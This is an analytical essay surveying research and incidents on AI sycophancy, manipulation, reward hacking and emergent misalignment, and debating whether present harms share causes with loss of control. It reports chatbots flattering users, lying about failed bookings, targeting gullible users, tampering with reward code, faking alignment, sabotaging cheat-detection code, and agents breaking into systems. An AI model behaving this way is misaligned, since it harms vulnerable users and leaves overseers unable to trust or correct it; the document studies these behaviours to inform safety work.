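Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour answers that endorse a user's mistake or answers that correct it. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers of each kind and scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake got the higher average score. When the researchers then had a chatbot write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others.

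Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters, Shapira and colleagues expect more sycophancy when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as with a thumbs-up button. They haven't tested this prediction.

They also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the toy example with *w* at 1, a penalty of 0.2 cancels B's lead and keeps flattery at its original 10 per cent. Earlier experiments by other researchers found that such penalties work. The difficulty is detecting agreement reliably, since a chatbot can endorse a belief just by leaving out the evidence against it.

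### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave the details three days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and different uses of memory and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In terms of the toy example, *w* went up. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

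OpenAI had tested the model in several ways before the launch:

- Automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of the model's personality, generally looked good. None of the tests used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy.
- The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
- A small group of ordinary users tried the model and seemed to like it.
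- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI sided with the users and launched the model. It later called this "the wrong call". The user trial was poorly suited to finding the fault because it measured approval, and the training had just pushed the model towards winning users' approval.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

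This case is awkward for both sides of the dispute. An alignment method contributed to the harm, so more work of the same kind would not obviously have fixed it. But OpenAI's written guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots, though their work wasn't part of the launch process. The immediate remedy was to bring back an old model, which required no research. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of the cause because the company hasn't published the weights it gave to the different rewards.

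### An experiment with gullible users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, reported what happened when they trained a chatbot on users' ratings alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process. They used four settings:

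- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In bookings, the chatbot's booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.
- In requests for advice, users were unsure about trying something harmful for the first time. The chatbot learned to leave out the bad consequences.
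- In political discussions, it learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme opinions.

At first every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour, which is unrealistic, particularly for therapy. So Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with a mixture of users. Some had descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and only these users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up just 2 per cent of users, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

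Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not reveal this. In the 2 per cent version, the chatbot scored the same as before the training. The obvious remedies did not work well either. Adding ordinary safety data, even as 75 per cent of the training material, improved the test scores but made little difference to the harmful behaviour. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but it backfired with the bookings. The chatbot stopped lying about them and started talking users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

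The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers designed their ratings so that manipulation could score well. It shows that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in commercial products. GPT-4o's sycophancy, by contrast, was general enough for users to notice within days, and nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that it singled out vulnerable people. A chatbot that singled out a vulnerable 2% of users would be much harder to catch, because about 980 people in a trial of 1,000 would see nothing wrong.

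### OpenAI's figures on people in crisis

In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. More than 170 clinicians had helped it define good answers to people in distress, write examples of them and rate responses. The company then retrained GPT-5 and measured the change in three ways.

| Measure | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
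|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing possible signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in substandard answers in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired answers as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Satisfactory answers in OpenAI's automated test, August's GPT-5 → October's | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |

These are large improvements. The clinicians' ratings are probably the most trustworthy because the raters had relevant training, but pairs of clinicians agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. By their ratings, roughly half of the undesired answers about suicide remained.

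The automated test exaggerates the improvement. According to OpenAI's addendum to its GPT-5 safety report, the company built the new tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly. Suppose two models each fail at random on a tenth of all prompts. If testers collect 100 prompts on which the first model failed, the first scores 0 on them and the second scores about 90, although neither is safer. Choosing prompts this way may explain some of the jump from 27 to 92 per cent.

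The estimates from real use avoid that problem but have others. OpenAI decided what counted as a substandard answer and relied on its own software to find the rare relevant conversations. It reported the falls as percentages without saying how common substandard answers had been, so a 65 per cent fall could mean a drop from 20 in 100 to 7, or from 2 in 100 to 0.7.

None of the figures measures whether fewer people were harmed. To find out, researchers would have to follow users after the conversation, or compare what happened to similar people who used different versions of the chatbot.

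Outsiders can't search ChatGPT's traffic, so they test its models with their own prompts. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate put the same 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs to GPT-4o and to the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had launched in August. It counted 52 harmful answers from GPT-4o and 63 from GPT-5. This suggests that a newer model isn't necessarily safer. It doesn't refute OpenAI's October figures, because the group tested an earlier version of GPT-5, without ChatGPT's additional safeguards. Common Sense Media independently tested the products of 2026 and found that some protections in ChatGPT's teen version did not work as intended, but it checked product features, not OpenAI's percentages.

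### Automated researchers

AI agents can now do some of the time-consuming work of testing one alignment method after another. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour and shared the results. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

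A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. If a model answers truthfully in 40 per cent of test cases before training and 70 per cent afterwards, the method has closed half the gap. The agents also had to avoid any significant loss in the model's ability in maths, general knowledge and following instructions.

The agents found improvements for all ten faults. The best methods generally also helped on tests the agents had never seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements varied widely in size. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. For sycophancy, they closed only 23 and 29 per cent in two runs that served as a baseline for other comparisons.

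The comparison with people favoured the agents. The 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude more modestly that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine. They also found the agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

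In a further trial, closer to a commercial product, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The trained model scored 65 per cent on a test covering the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. That is impressive for so little data, though Anthropic ran the trial and developed both the models and the testing tool.

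The study's definition of sycophancy is also much narrower than the complaint in the lawsuits. It covers only giving in to a false belief that the user has stated. A model could do this less often and still encourage a delusion that a user has developed with it over several months. Chen and colleagues did not test the models with real users or check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

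Their approach depends on having a good test for the fault. Much alignment research has no such test, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automating this research could produce errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Even when a fault is easy to measure, someone has to notice it first. In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, complain that developers deal with harms one at a time, sometimes only after someone has been hurt.

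### Accidental and intentional harm

*Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* (Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, 2023) gives in its title a simple rule for where to expect these methods to work. Accidental harms happen to people using the product normally. Early language models, for example, could produce bigoted text in response to an innocent prompt. The paper credits RLHF with largely solving this problem, which made it possible to sell chatbots to the public.

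One view is that alignment is pointless against a determined adversary. A government can train its own model, and a fraudster with a small budget can pay someone to retrain a freely available model until it no longer refuses anything. Defences against these adversaries have to be outside the model, as they are for scam emails. Alignment helps more against casual wrongdoers, such as a teenager who wants help with bullying. Most of them won't install and modify a model, so refusals and the company's monitoring of accounts work reasonably well together.

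The Grok images fit this account of casual misuse, since refusals would have stopped most of the people who made them. But refusals on one company's product don't stop a wrongdoer who runs a modified model on their own computer.

The evidence on accidental harm supports the rule less well. GPT-4o's users had not tricked it into flattering them, and training meant to make the model more helpful contributed to the harm. Narayanan and colleagues did warn that RLHF is hard to get right and that some aligned chatbots had been harmful anyway. The rule holds up well for insults and bigotry, which most raters dislike, but less well for flattery, because raters often like it.

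People in crisis don't fit neatly into either category. Suppose a suicidal teenager asks a chatbot about methods and says the question is for a short story. He is deliberately getting round a safeguard, as an adversary would, but he is also the person it is meant to protect. Alignment can still help him, because he probably won't retrain another model if the chatbot refuses. But the developer can't excuse its failure by saying that he tricked the chatbot.

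Narayanan and colleagues also expected that technical methods alone would not prevent serious accidents with autonomous agents. In 2026 Anthropic investigated incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during misconfigured security tests. It found that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, but says the most worrying behaviour remains difficult to find before release. No adversary was involved, so under the simple version of the rule, alignment training should have prevented the incidents.

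### Conversations that last for months

Researchers mostly test short exchanges, whereas Sewell Setzer used Character.AI for about ten months. The simulated conversations in Chen and colleagues' main experiment had at most five turns, and those in Williams and colleagues' had one or two.

Small failure rates add up over many messages. If a chatbot gave a dangerous answer once in 1,000 answers, at random, someone who received 500 answers would have a 39 per cent chance of getting at least one dangerous one. Real failures aren't random, and they may be more likely late in a conversation, when the chatbot is responding to hundreds of its own earlier messages as well as the user's.

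In August 2025 OpenAI said its safeguards needed strengthening in long conversations. In October it reported that its latest models were more than 95 per cent reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations based on real situations. That is encouraging, but it still leaves up to one failure in 20 on these hard cases, and OpenAI chose both the cases and the standard for judging them.

### Harms and fixes that depend on the company

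Clearview's face search was plainly an intended use, and better alignment can't make it harmless. Products designed to hold people's attention are harder to classify. Laukkonen and colleagues count "engagement hacking" as a failure of alignment, which is fair if the developer wanted to help its users and the training went wrong. But a chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager talking until three in the morning is working as intended if its developer wanted to maximize time spent in the app.

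A company may also know how to correct a fault and choose not to. Williams and colleagues point out that users' ratings cost nothing to collect, and that satisfied customers use a product more. Making a chatbot less flattering may therefore lower the ratings and usage figures by which managers judge it. In April 2025, OpenAI gave good user ratings more weight than its testers' doubts when it released an update to GPT-4o.

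When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users missed the older model's warmth, and under pressure from them OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Yet in the October comparison, clinicians found that GPT-4o gave considerably more undesired answers to people in distress than the new GPT-5. By then OpenAI had begun redirecting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, so it could better protect people in crisis without taking a popular model away from everyone else.

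## Do present harms and future loss of control have the same causes?

Some researchers think the same weakness in training can lead a chatbot to flatter a delusional user and an AI system to escape human control. If they are right, work on flattery may also make loss of control less likely. Others treat the two as separate problems, or think that fixing one could make the other worse. Two further groups focus less on causes in training. One argues that present harms could add up to a catastrophe, and the other that dealing with these harms is the most practical protection against catastrophe.

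### Imperfect measures as a shared cause

A developer can't train a model directly on usefulness, so it has to train on a measure of it, such as raters' approval or the number of software tests a program passes. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that the gap between the measure and the real aim explains faults ranging from flattery to interference with the scoring.

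They write *r*\* for the true value of an answer and *r̃* for the score it gets in training. The gap is Δ = *r*\* − *r̃*. Reward hacking occurs when training makes high-scoring answers more common while their true value falls. The figures are invented, and the first two rows reuse the earlier example of the flawed business plan:

| Behaviour | True value *r*\* | Score *r̃* | Gap Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
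| Pointing out the flaw in a business plan | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Praising the same plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Repairing a program, with one small bug left | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Leaving the program broken and altering its tests | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Training on the score favours a chatbot that flatters its raters and a coding agent that alters its tests, although both behaviours are worse than the alternative. The chatbot scores well because raters like praise, while the coding agent changes how it is scored.

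Wang and colleagues rank such faults by severity. The mildest is exaggerating features that raters like, such as length or deference. Shortcuts come next, such as giving a correct answer with made-up reasoning, followed by manipulating the human or automated evaluator, and finally tampering with the tests or records. They expect faults to become more severe as models become more capable and training pushes harder, because a capable model has more ways to raise its score. They call this a hypothesis, and their survey reviews other people's results without testing it.

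The explanation is also so broad that it would apply equally to a school that teaches to the exam. Two faults caused by an imperfect measure can still need different cures, such as better raters for the business plan and a locked test file for the program. The claim of a shared cause is more useful if it predicts that a model trained into a small fault will later develop a serious one, and several research groups have tested this.

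### From flattery to tampering

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded progressively worse cheating. The model first earned rewards for echoing a user's political opinions, then for praising poor work, then for altering a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared finished. The researchers then gave it a task it had not trained on, in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials. A model that had not trained on the series never did so in 100,000 trials.

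The tampering rate is low, and the researchers had designed each step to lead to the next. So the experiment shows that training can lead from flattery to tampering, but not that commercial training does. Denison and colleagues also retrained the model to stop flattering people. Tampering then became rarer, which shows that the two faults were connected, but it did not disappear.

### Narrow training that spreads

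Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. They then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were badly misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

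The UK AI Security Institute notes in its research agenda that a later group reproduced the effect across several datasets and models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found it again in Qwen and Phi models trained on material such as risky financial advice. In most cases, the better a model had learned the narrow material, the more misaligned it became elsewhere. But the effect varied by question, with harmlessness scores ranging from 73, which counted as misaligned, to 99, which did not.

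Zhang and colleagues also trained models on real chemistry questions from an internet forum, once with the answers readers had voted best and once with those voted worst. The worst answers did more damage, but even the best ones made the models more misaligned in general. This suggests that part of the effect may occur because a model that trains on new material partly forgets its earlier safety training, whether or not the material is bad.

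None of these experiments involved an imperfect measure. Betley's team trained the model to imitate bad examples. Their result supports the idea that a fault can spread from one area to others, but it doesn't show that rewards in ordinary training produce such a fault.

### Cheating in Anthropic's own training tasks

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), which combined the two ideas. The researchers chose coding tasks from Claude's real training that a model could cheat on. They told the model about possible cheats, either in its instructions or by first training it on invented documents that described them, and then rewarded it for passing the tests.

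At about the point when the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in other situations. It cooperated with users who had malicious aims. In half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, its reasoning included plans to appear aligned. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of cases. Ordinary RLHF then made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but much of the misbehaviour remained in agentic tasks.

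Anthropic found that three remedies helped: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. With the third, the model still cheated, but the misbehaviour spread far less.

This last remedy is a problem for the simplest version of the shared-cause view, because the measure was as faulty as before. Betley's team similarly found that when the user in their training examples asked for insecure code for a computer-security class, the same code did not make the model broadly misaligned. So an imperfect measure can teach a model to cheat, but whether the cheating spreads apparently depends on how the training presents it.

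### Attempts to repeat the result

Outsiders could not repeat Anthropic's experiment exactly because its models and training tasks are private. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt it at UK AISI with four models that anyone can download. They used two Olmo models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and two models from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. In one version, the instructions described the cheats but told the models not to use them. In another, they trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents about the cheats.

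All four models learned to cheat in the first version, despite the instructions. In the second, both Olmo models did and both GPT-OSS models did not. Wider misalignment was much less consistent. Golechha and colleagues averaged each model's rate of bad behaviour over six tests:

| Model and version | Average over six tests | Test of framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, told of the cheats in its instructions | 4.0% | 18% |
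| Olmo 32B, told of the cheats in its instructions | 6.4% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B, trained on documents (two runs) | 12.8% and 10.0% | 65% and 39% |
| Olmo 32B, trained on documents (two runs) | 6.3% and 5.7% | 25% and 15% |

(The first two rows are for training without a penalty for drifting away from the original model.)

One test accounts for most of these averages. In the run that reached 12.8 per cent, the model tried to frame a colleague in 65 per cent of cases, and its average on the other five tests was about 2.4 per cent. Training on the documents also made two of the four models more misaligned before they had earned any reward for cheating, which Anthropic had not seen in its experiment. So some of the misalignment may come from training on documents about cheating rather than from being rewarded for it.

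Other attempts in 2026 had mixed results. Researchers trained two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, on a wide range of coding tasks without any planted documents. Both came to cheat often but showed almost no wider misalignment. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems, found that cheating carries over from one problem to another much more readily in GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models. In *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, models trained on examples of fairly harmless cheating did go on to cheat where it required serious harm.

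Together, the experiments show fairly well that training models on imperfect measures leads them to cheat, and that cheating in one task often leads to cheating in similar ones. Cheating developed into a general hostility to human interests in Anthropic's experiment and occasionally in the open models. Whether this happens seems to depend on the model and on what else it has learned. Cases where it didn't happen are probably under-reported, since researchers seldom publish null results.

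### A technical problem and its uses

Paul Christiano, whom Florida's motion against OpenAI quotes, is the best-known defender of keeping the two subjects separate. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, published in December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he wrote that he worked on alignment mainly because of the risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction. He put the probability of such a catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent.

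Companies were using alignment methods to make chatbots extremely cautious and inoffensive. Christiano worried that if people came to think of that as the purpose of alignment, those who found the chatbots irritating might turn against the whole field. He didn't blame the companies, and he thought customers should be free to choose less cautious products. One reader replied that a backlash had already begun. Stability AI had removed sexual images from the training data of its image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.0, and some annoyed users had started to train their own models.

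Christiano described existing systems as already misaligned, and his first example was that ChatGPT made up facts and then defended them when challenged. He wanted researchers to practise on such faults, especially dishonesty, because he expected it to become harder to deal with once people could no longer check a model's claims. He argued that the ability to control a model is separate from the decision about how to use that ability, not that present faults and future catastrophes have different causes. This is a weaker claim than his title suggests, as a commenter told him. Under this distinction, disliking a particular restriction on a model is no reason to doubt the value of being able to control it.

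Christiano's warning against judging alignment research by its products means that a chatbot refusing a harmless request doesn't show that the research has failed. It also means that a chatbot never offending anyone doesn't show that the research will work on a much more capable system. Christiano left it to regulators and legislators to decide how to restrict the uses of AI, so on harmful uses he is closer to the critics of alignment research than they might expect.

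Others think the dangers are different in kind. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak about existential risk. He said then that his concerns were different from those of Timnit Gebru, DAIR's founder, and that hers were not "existentially serious". The traditional argument for this distinction comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An extremely capable AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might resist being switched off and take over factories and power stations, because both would help it make more paperclips. The same would be true of almost any other goal. When face-recognition software picked the wrong man in Detroit, it was not resisting shutdown or seizing resources in pursuit of a goal.

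Present systems already share one fault with the AI in the paperclip story, which pursues a target that leaves out most of what people care about. Training on thumbs-up ratings produced this fault in GPT-4o. The story also requires an AI that can plan and overcome resistance, and GPT-4o's flattery didn't need that capability. In a later exchange below his post, Christiano considered both the fault and the capability when asked how he would judge whether GPT-4 might kill everyone. He said he would first test whether it was capable of taking over and, if it was, look for sudden shifts to new kinds of reward hacking.

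### When curing one harm worsens another

Jha and colleagues think the two kinds of danger can require opposite treatment. They contrast harms from incompetence with harms from misdirected competence, in which a system is good at something it shouldn't be doing. An AI takeover would always involve misdirected competence, because an incompetent system couldn't manage it. Present harms can come from either incompetence, as in biased predictive policing, or misdirected competence, as in a video site that keeps people watching until they are addicted.

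Improving a system's competence reduces the first class of harm but may increase the second, as in their example of reducing hallucinations. A more competent model may have more situational awareness, or knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. If it were also misaligned, it could behave well only during tests or deliberately do badly on them.

Flattery can present the same difficulty. To make a chatbot contradict a user who has developed a delusional theory, a developer might give the model better access to established facts or train it to refuse to help with the theory. The first remedy could increase the model's situational awareness. The second gives the developer more power to overrule what users believe, which could worry anyone who fears that people will gradually lose influence over society. A chatbot that never judges its users would avoid both problems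 but would flatter them.

If raters penalise a model during training whenever its written reasoning contains something objectionable, the model may stop writing the objectionable part and still act on it. The product would seem safer, but a serious fault would be harder to find.

Nobody knows how large these conflicts are. Jha and colleagues list two open questions: how often work on hallucination also increases the abilities a model would need for deception, and whether models with better situational awareness are also more able to underperform in tests. Until someone measures this, the conflict is plausible but not established.

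They consider the objection that the aims seldom conflict in practice, and agree that some measures help with all of them, such as removing harmful material from the training data or having outsiders test a model. But outside testers find only the kinds of problems they test for, so an auditor who checks whether a model can copy itself to another computer will learn nothing about racial bias. They say that anyone who thinks the aims are broadly compatible should argue for that view, and that they haven't found any such arguments in print.

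Two further points weaken the case for conflict. Companies have commercial reasons to make their models more competent, so refusing to do safety research on hallucinations would probably delay dangerous capabilities very little, and people would keep receiving false medical advice. Incompetence alone can also be catastrophic. If a government connected AI to its nuclear weapons, a stupid mistake could kill millions of people.

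### Small harms that add up

Researchers usually imagine an AI catastrophe as a single event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken the systems a society relies on, until a shock that the society would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where no single emission does noticeable damage.

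Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and combine them into networks that attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens constantly, so people censor themselves and trust one another less. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth.

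Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. Governments struggle to restore order because years of disinformation have made people unwilling to believe them. The AI systems that run hospitals and communications make errors that were tolerable in normal times but now worsen the crisis. Countries are too occupied with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

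The two hypotheses differ in how the damage spreads. In the decisive version, one superintelligent system affects all of society at once, and each success makes the next easier. In the accumulative version, several ordinary AI systems, which need not be hostile or particularly intelligent, each affect a different part of society, such as finance or elections, and the effects reinforce one another.

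Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that disrupted economies everywhere. The example is only half convincing, because the world economy recovered. The second objection is that nobody could predict how so many small effects will combine. She accepts that the hypothesis is complex but sees this as an advantage, because it gives people a reason to monitor several parts of society for early signs of instability. She would like researchers to simulate such processes, but does not say where the critical thresholds lie.

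The scenario therefore shows that an accumulative catastrophe is conceivable, but not how likely it is. The catastrophe depends heavily on the attack on the power grids, which would be a disaster even in a healthy society. It also differs from loss of control in the usual sense, because people lose control of events while the AI systems may be doing what their owners intend.

If Kasirzadeh is right, though, a strict division between present and existential risks makes little sense. A regulator who limits surveillance or financial instability today would also reduce the risk of a later collapse, and a model that follows its owner's instructions perfectly would not protect against that collapse. She recommends central control of advanced AI for the decisive risks, modelled on the rules for nuclear weapons. She wants a network of bodies for the accumulative risks, each watching one sector and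 sharing what it finds, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

### Present harms as the practical route

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think that extinction through a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, and argue that people would see it coming if it ever became likely. A superintelligent AI could do without humans only if machines ran the mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories. Each major step towards such an economy would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. So would any decision to give AI control over weapons of mass destruction, which Richards and colleagues would oppose even if the AI were not very intelligent.

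An AI might instead persuade people to do its work. Richards and colleagues respond that the obvious way to prepare is to deal with manipulation that already happens, much of it by human fraudsters. Companies already train staff to recognise scam emails, and could do the same for AI-generated lies. They don't think that guessing the tactics of a future superintelligence, though it might be interesting, would suggest any specific rule or defence.

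Richards and colleagues also object to the reasoning that, because extinction would be infinitely bad, even a tiny probability of it outweighs every ordinary problem. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Governments can pass only so many laws in a year, and researchers can study only so many dangers. They would continue some research on extreme risks but would not make it a global priority. They add that rules designed for a rogue AI can get in the way of other rules. A limit on the free release of models, for example, might make AI less transparent and strengthen monopolies.

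The comparison with Pascal doesn't work against Christiano, because his estimate of 10 to 20 per cent isn't tiny. If he is right, extinction deserves great attention without any appeal to infinity, though Richards and colleagues have a good case if the probability is one in a million. They disagree about the probability, which arithmetic can't settle.

Checkpoints help only if someone notices them and is willing to stop. A company that automates one more factory has a commercial reason to continue, and so do its competitors. The essay points out that people still build the data centres. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did real damage without controlling a mine or a factory.

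One can take the practical route without sharing this optimism. Stephen Casper, a researcher who takes existential risk seriously, answered Christiano in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*. He had no quarrel with Christiano's main point but wanted to emphasise how much carries over from present problems to future ones:

- Safe self-driving cars require ways to recognise an unfamiliar situation and handle it.
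- Good recommendation systems require ways to work out what people really want, as opposed to what they click on.
- Control of AI weapons requires national and international law.
- Protection against discrimination and deepfakes requires legal definitions of harm and a way for people to get redress.

Casper thought the laws might matter most, since a legal system accustomed to examining AI products would also hinder a dangerous one. He also disagreed with Christiano about what was most likely to cause a backlash. He thought existential-risk researchers had lost more potential allies by dismissing work on present harms than they would lose through overcautious chatbots.

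A commenter replied that if the field worked only on existing products, it would neglect some problems, including how to detect deception in systems more capable than today's. Casper agreed and said he wanted the two fields to overlap, not merge. That seems right, because work on present harms produces methods and institutions that may be useful later, but a problem that doesn't exist in any current product won't cause complaints or injuries for a regulator to act on.

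### Which position fits which harm

The claim of a shared cause best fits unintended behaviour such as GPT-4o's flattery, since training that began with flattery has in rare cases led to tampering. For such behaviour, alignment research on present products is also research on loss of control, as long as it removes the fault and not just its visible signs. Christiano's distinction still matters somewhat, because a method that works on a chatbot may fail on a system that understands how people are testing it.

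The conflict that Jha and colleagues describe is more relevant to harms caused by poor performance. More accurate face recognition might have spared Robert Williams his arrest, and it has little to do with keeping control of advanced AI. But it would also help police follow people who have done nothing wrong. In a similar example from Jha and colleagues, researchers found that commercial face-analysis software, including IBM's, made more mistakes with darker-skinned people. IBM had also tested face-recognition software with the New York police. More varied training data would correct the mistakes, but it would not help people who mainly object to the police using the software at all.

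Flaws in training do not explain the harm from intended uses such as Clearview's face search, unless the company's pursuit of profit counts as pursuing an imperfect measure. If such uses contribute to a catastrophe, they do so by adding to other harms over time, since surveillance and the loss of rights are two of the pressures that accumulate in Kasirzadeh's scenario. The Dutch childcare benefits affair fits here too, because it harmed the families and also damaged trust in the state.

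In cases of misuse, the fault again lies with people, and the practical route fits best. A rogue AI that needed money could use deepfakes just as the fraudsters did at Arup. Requiring staff to confirm every large transfer by calling a known number would work against both. It would be less effective against an AI that already controlled the company's telephone system, so defences against human criminals cover only part of the danger from a capable AI.

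## Does product-safety law work for harms that come before sale or cannot be undone?

Recalls and damages come after something has gone wrong. That is often enough for a kettle, but it is weak protection against harm an AI system does before anyone has bought it, or harm too large for any company to repair or pay for. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still testing attacked another company, so lawyers and politicians now have a real case of harm before sale to debate. No AI accident has yet been too large to pay for, and the debate about such accidents relies on economic theory and rough guesses at probabilities.

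### Tests, development and recalls

Many proposals for regulating AI follow the same sequence. A developer builds a model, testers evaluate it, and the developer then releases it or goes back to work on it. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that this sequence will not protect people from advanced AI, because tests don't reliably show how a model will behave after release, and a model can do serious harm while its developer is still building or testing it.

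His evidence about tests came from small experiments. In one, a robot trained on human ratings to grasp an object learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. In another, the researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop organisms in a computer simulation from evolving to reproduce faster. He measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it.

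These examples were already old in 2023 and involved systems far simpler than a chatbot. There are now better examples from commercial products. OpenAI's launch tests missed GPT-4o's flattery in 2025, and Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal the misalignment behind its models' break-ins at real organisations. Tests find many faults, but a clean result is weak evidence that a capable model is safe.

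Korzekwa thought AI systems could cause harm during development. He expected that systems able to plan might well seek influence outside their training and testing environment, and that developers would find this hard to prevent and perhaps hard to notice. He added that a program does not need to be intelligent to spread between computers. In 1988 the Morris worm, released from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet within 24 hours.

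Product law also tends to assume that people can correct their mistakes. Korzekwa doesn't discuss this assumption directly, though he says the stakes are much higher for AI than for ordinary products. If a brake line fails on one car, mechanics can replace it on all the others. OpenAI needed only about a day to restore the old version of GPT-4o. But a developer can't recall a model that strangers have downloaded or one that has copied itself to other people's computers, and a recall does nothing for people who have already died.

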